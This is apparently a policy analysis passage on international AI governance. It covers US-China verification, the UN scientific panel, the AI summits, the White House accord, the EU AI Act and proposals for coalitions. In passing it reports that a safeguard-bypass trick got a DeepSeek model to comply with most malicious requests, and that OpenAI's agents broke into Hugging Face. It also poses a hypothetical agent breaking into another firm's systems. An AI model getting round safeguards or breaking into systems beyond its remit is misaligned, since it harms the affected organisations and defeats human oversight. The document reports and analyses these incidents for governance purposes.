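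American officials would also have to believe that China takes the danger seriously enough to restrain its own companies. The Chinese government has the power to restrain them. But Anthropic reported that, as of 2025, only 3 of China's 13 leading AI developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's testing center found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for similar American models.

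These results show that Chinese developers have been less careful about misuse, but they are weak evidence of whether China's leaders would keep an agreement on superintelligence. A government can tolerate weak safeguards in a chatbot and still fear losing control of a much more powerful system. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, though he has not said what China would give up to ensure it.

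Finally, American leaders would have to believe that a race is more dangerous than letting a rival inspect their laboratories. Many of the people who run those laboratories now say something close to this, but the president, who would have to approve any agreement, does not. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers global cooperation unlikely before a major incident and describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

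### What the Chinese would have to believe

Chinese officials would need to believe that inspectors would check American projects as strictly as Chinese ones. They have little reason to believe that now, because the US president won't "open it up" to China and so is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a classified data center.

Chinese officials would also worry that inspectors' findings could guide an attack, since some American strategists openly recommend threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. A Chinese general could cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as a reason to keep inspectors out, even though IAEA inspectors did not cause the bombing.

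An agreement would also have to survive American elections. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with it. In September 2026, Trump dismissed cooperation with China within a day of the White House announcing the AI Dialogue. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether Trump would still support an inspectorate a year after signing, let alone whether his successor would.

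China may find it hardest to believe that the limits would not keep it permanently in second place. Anthropic writes that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would let the United States deter aggression, and that democracies should set the rules for AI. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. If both countries stopped where they are, China would still have weaker models and a shortage of chips. The Soviet Union rejected a similar position when it turned down the Baruch Plan.

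A limit on absolute capability would be easier for China to accept, because Chinese companies could catch up to it while American ones waited. American officials would find such a limit much harder to accept, since their country would lose its lead. A compromise might let China catch up partway in return for inspections, but both governments would first have to decide that avoiding a disaster matters more than their exact positions in the race.

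The two governments can learn more about each other before they settle all of this. They could start by agreeing on which incidents to report through the new channel and how soon. If the next report is prompt and accurate, the other side will have some evidence that the sender could be honest about its own failures. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss it in mid-December, when AsiaOne expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

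## What governments have set up instead

Governments have acted without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Most of what they have set up assesses evidence or sets standards, and none of it can stop a training run. A European Union law comes closest, letting officials test frontier models and take them off the European market.

| Arrangement | Which tasks it performs | What it cannot do |
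|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence | Demand data from companies |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None directly, though governments can discuss all four there | Adopt binding rules |
| Network of national AI institutes | Assesses models and develops common tests | Demand access to a model or block its release |
| AI summits | Commission evidence and collect voluntary promises | Check whether anyone keeps a promise |
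| White House accord | Sets broad standards, which companies pay auditors to check | Give officials access or penalize a breach |
| EU AI Act | All four, for models on the European market | Stop a company from training or using a model elsewhere |

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN's scientific panel has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (United Nations report, July 2026). Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

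The panel reported that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

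The panel's 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, broadly agreed on the report, which makes the findings harder for either government to dismiss as the other's propaganda. But the panel reports once a year, and a frontier model can be out of date before the next report. The panel plans shorter briefs in between, on the environment, child safety and how well existing AI rules work, though none of these is mainly about the pace of frontier development.

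The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue drew 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members could take part alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Some participants in a discussion they later organized saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance.

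Before the meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is understandable, since those that cannot afford advanced chips need them more than they need limits on others' training runs. But it suggests that a UN body run by majority vote would not necessarily make pacing its priority.

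The UN dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs rather than an agreement. Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives there, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). None of them would restrain a frontier developer. Guterres is about to leave office, and the General Assembly has authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

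### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A smaller group of governments had already said more about the danger. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognizing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the safety commitments that some of them have since weakened, and ten governments and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

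Later summits put more emphasis on investment and use. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave company executives a prominent place. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its seven themes include job skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and "safety" does not appear. The section on security describes "industry-led voluntary measures" as important and contains no call for governments to require anything.

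The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi as the text became easier to sign, partly because of a change of government in Washington. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, adds that medium-sized powers have become less willing to accept strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. The New Delhi declaration came before the Hugging Face breach, however, so it is not a good guide to what the same governments would sign now.

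### The national institutes

The AI safety institutes have the most technical skill of any part of the summit process. Britain founded the first in 2023, and the United States soon followed. Their network, which does not include China, has held joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods, so that a result from one institute means the same thing at another.

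The British and American AI safety institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. They are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Neither can require a developer to provide access to a model. The American center tests models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any compulsory license or approval. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while the center's parent agency is only consulted, so Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the center would use the early access for its tests.

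Money is another limit. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a major AI company spends in a week. Testers can still do a lot with a small budget if companies cooperate. But Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which a network like this one would order companies to pause. Today, a company could respond to such an order by ending its agreement.

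### The White House accord

The American government's main response to the incidents of summer 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. The signatories were Trump and executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

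1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

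If the auditor finds that a company's monitoring missed an AI agent that broke into another firm's computers, the auditor tells a committee of the company's own directors, who have the problem fixed. None of these four layers requires anyone to tell the government, the public or the other companies, which may be running similar agents with the same weakness.

Critics have focused on this. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Trump gave a similar description, praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and comparing the accord to a constitution. Courts normally enforce a constitution, but the accord has no regulator and no penalties. It also sets no limit on capability or speed, so a company could comply fully while developing AI as fast as it liked.

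The accord can reasonably be defended. It covers training as well as release, and companies do some of their riskiest work with models nobody outside has seen. Six fierce competitors have now publicly accepted outside audits, which several of them had said little about before. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, though a president's signature does not exempt them from competition law. The text leaves room to turn the measures into law later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

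Whether he is right depends on what politicians do next. Congress could take the four layers, add a duty to report to a public agency and have most of a licensing law. But politicians who dislike regulation can also cite the accord as a reason not to pass such a law.

### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act makes the same ideas compulsory. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

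In the example above, the company would have to report the break-in to the Commission's AI Office. The office could demand documents, examine the model and have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Most large developers have agreed to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider it vulnerable to political pressure, but a company that ignores it still has to obey the Act.

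The Act's weakness is that its duties come with putting a model on the European market. If an American company kept its best model for its own researchers in California, that model would be largely beyond the Act's reach, though it is the kind that matters for recursive self-improvement. The accord covers such a model in principle but has no force.

Europe's commitment to regulating AI is also in doubt. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months. Those rules don't concern frontier models, but the delay reflects the same worry about competitiveness that led France and Germany to lobby for weaker duties on developers in 2023. The EU had hoped that other governments would copy the Act, as many copied its privacy law, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that this hasn't happened yet.

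### The leaders' call for an institution

Eight days before the accord, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement with a more international aim. At its launch it had 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, with a separate request for each of three groups:

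- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

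The leaders' text is more cautious than the call for binding safety measures described in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). It does not specify which law would make testing mandatory, and it lists mandatory testing among the actions for companies. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to founding the proposed institution. The leaders still went further than anything in the New Delhi declaration, which 16 of the 20 countries had endorsed seven months earlier.

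The signatories are unusually varied and include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The total later passed 30 countries. The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). An institution founded by the signatories alone would therefore have almost no frontier developers to inspect.

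### Britain's attempt at a G20 compact

Britain takes over the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, where both powers already have a seat. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use the post to broker a global AI agreement, presenting Britain as a neutral mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

Andy Burnham spoke to a committee of senior members of parliament on 30 November (transcribed by Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute stressed that this was highly uncertain. He added that British organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

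*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

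The plan consists of standards and a promise of inspection. It has no compute threshold, no limit on pace and no new organization, which may make it easier to sign. The hardest part is ensuring that the experts are independent. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, reminded Burnham that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Nobody has said who would choose the experts under the compact or what they could publish.

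The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any text. Even so, after the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, which has no legal power over anyone but writes standards that national regulators often adopt. A similar board for AI would not need a treaty, but it would depend on American regulators to apply its standards to American companies, and no current law authorizes them to do that.

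Britain has no such law either. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. This makes some sense, since a British law might only drive work abroad. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has more to regulate than most countries, and other governments may wonder why it wants them to accept checks it has not yet imposed at home. For now Britain relies on promises from developers, and in early December several also agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

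### What countries without frontier companies can do

Most governments could not order a frontier developer to do anything, but they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the EU does. They can also inspect data centers in their own territory, train evaluators and share what they learn. Any UN member can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, and smaller countries have a large majority there.

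The Netherlands, a signatory of the leaders' call, has much more power than its size suggests because it is home to ASML, whose machines TSMC needs to make the most advanced chips. A Dutch refusal to sell the machines would eventually slow frontier AI everywhere, but it would take years to have much effect because existing chips and machines would keep working. The American government would surely retaliate.

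The Dutch have also been moving in the other direction. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Three months later they signed the call for control of frontier models. A country can want both reliable chips and safe AI, but a government that depends on Washington for chips will be careful about how it demands safety.

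These countries cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere or using it in its own research. If all the signatories banned models that had not passed an independent test, an American developer could choose not to sell to them. Their citizens would lose a useful product, and an accident in California could still reach their hospitals and banks over the internet.

### Should the UN concentrate on incidents?

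If the UN can't restrain developers, it might do better with a smaller task. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle what they can at home and leave cross-border problems to the UN. She gave the example of monitoring AI incidents. A single shared system could detect them and warn everyone, while nearly 200 separate systems would each cover only a part.

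*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, says that the scientific panel and the dialogue have no structured way to exchange information. It therefore recommends that the UN give the panel's evidence a formal place in the negotiations before May. It also recommends assembling a common safety baseline from existing codes and setting up a fund so that poorer countries can take part.

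All of this is feasible and fairly cheap. The objection is that reports come after the incident, and collecting them would not slow anyone down. The system would also depend on companies to report honestly, and most of the companies that matter are American. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the panel and the dialogue, calls winning over the US government "an extremely uphill task". He does not expect the UN to change much soon, because the first chance to strengthen either body is a review in 2027 or 2028.

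Better evidence could change what governments are willing to do. Airlines and regulators learned a lot about safety by sharing reports of near misses. The same would be true of AI if near misses came before a serious accident and were small enough to learn from.

### Should a coalition start without the largest powers?

The signatories of the leaders' call could found their institution now. It could write tests, train inspectors and pool incident reports, so that it would be ready if the United States and China changed their minds. It would also give other countries an alternative to the two powers' own projects. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so the set of institutions that countries can choose from is already forming without the signatories of the call.

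*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) raises the obvious objection that Britain's plan for global guardrails can't succeed without the United States and China. The objection is clearly right about inspection and restriction, but less convincing about standards, which can spread without the largest powers if companies find it easier to meet one good standard than twenty different ones.

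A coalition would also have to withstand American pressure. Wilkinson and colleagues think fear of an American backlash is one reason the EU has moved away from safety and toward competitiveness. Thirty governments would be harder to intimidate than one, but only if they stayed together when the United States offered some of them better access to chips.

### Does a crisis have to come first?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any of this will lead to binding rules under present conditions. They think the deadlock comes from the main players' incentives, so better summits will not end it. They say they don't want a crisis, but think one might end the deadlock by making inaction worse than agreement and weakening those who normally block a deal.

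Their historical cases give the argument some support. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and the other on emergency assistance. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. They cite COVID-19 as a cautionary example because the response was disjointed. They conclude that crises produce better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place.

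They therefore want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines, giving the AI institutes emergency powers and setting up ways to shut down a dangerous model. They also want private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotlines.

One serious objection is that if the crisis is an AI system nobody can control, there may be no chance to negotiate afterward. Guterres's advice to governments at the launch of the panel's report was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Another serious objection is that a disaster could divide the powers instead of uniting them, particularly if each suspected the other of causing it.

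The examples also show that a crisis tends to produce rules for handling accidents rather than limits on the technology. The 1986 conventions required countries to report nuclear accidents and help each other, but did not limit how many reactors anyone could build. A comparable AI accident might lead to a good incident-reporting system without any rules on the pace of AI development.

Events since the paper appeared have been a small test of its theory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other companies disclosed incidents of their own. These led to some short pauses, the leaders' call and a voluntary accord. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that the incidents did too little damage to count as a crisis. But nobody can say in advance how much damage would be enough, so the theory is a poor basis for waiting.

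Chatham House suggests that governments draft agreements now and leave enforcement, cost sharing and the limits on sovereignty until the time comes to approve them. The advice to prepare is sound whether or not a crisis comes, but the postponed questions are the ones that have kept the United States and China from agreeing, and their negotiators would have to settle them in a hurry after a disaster.
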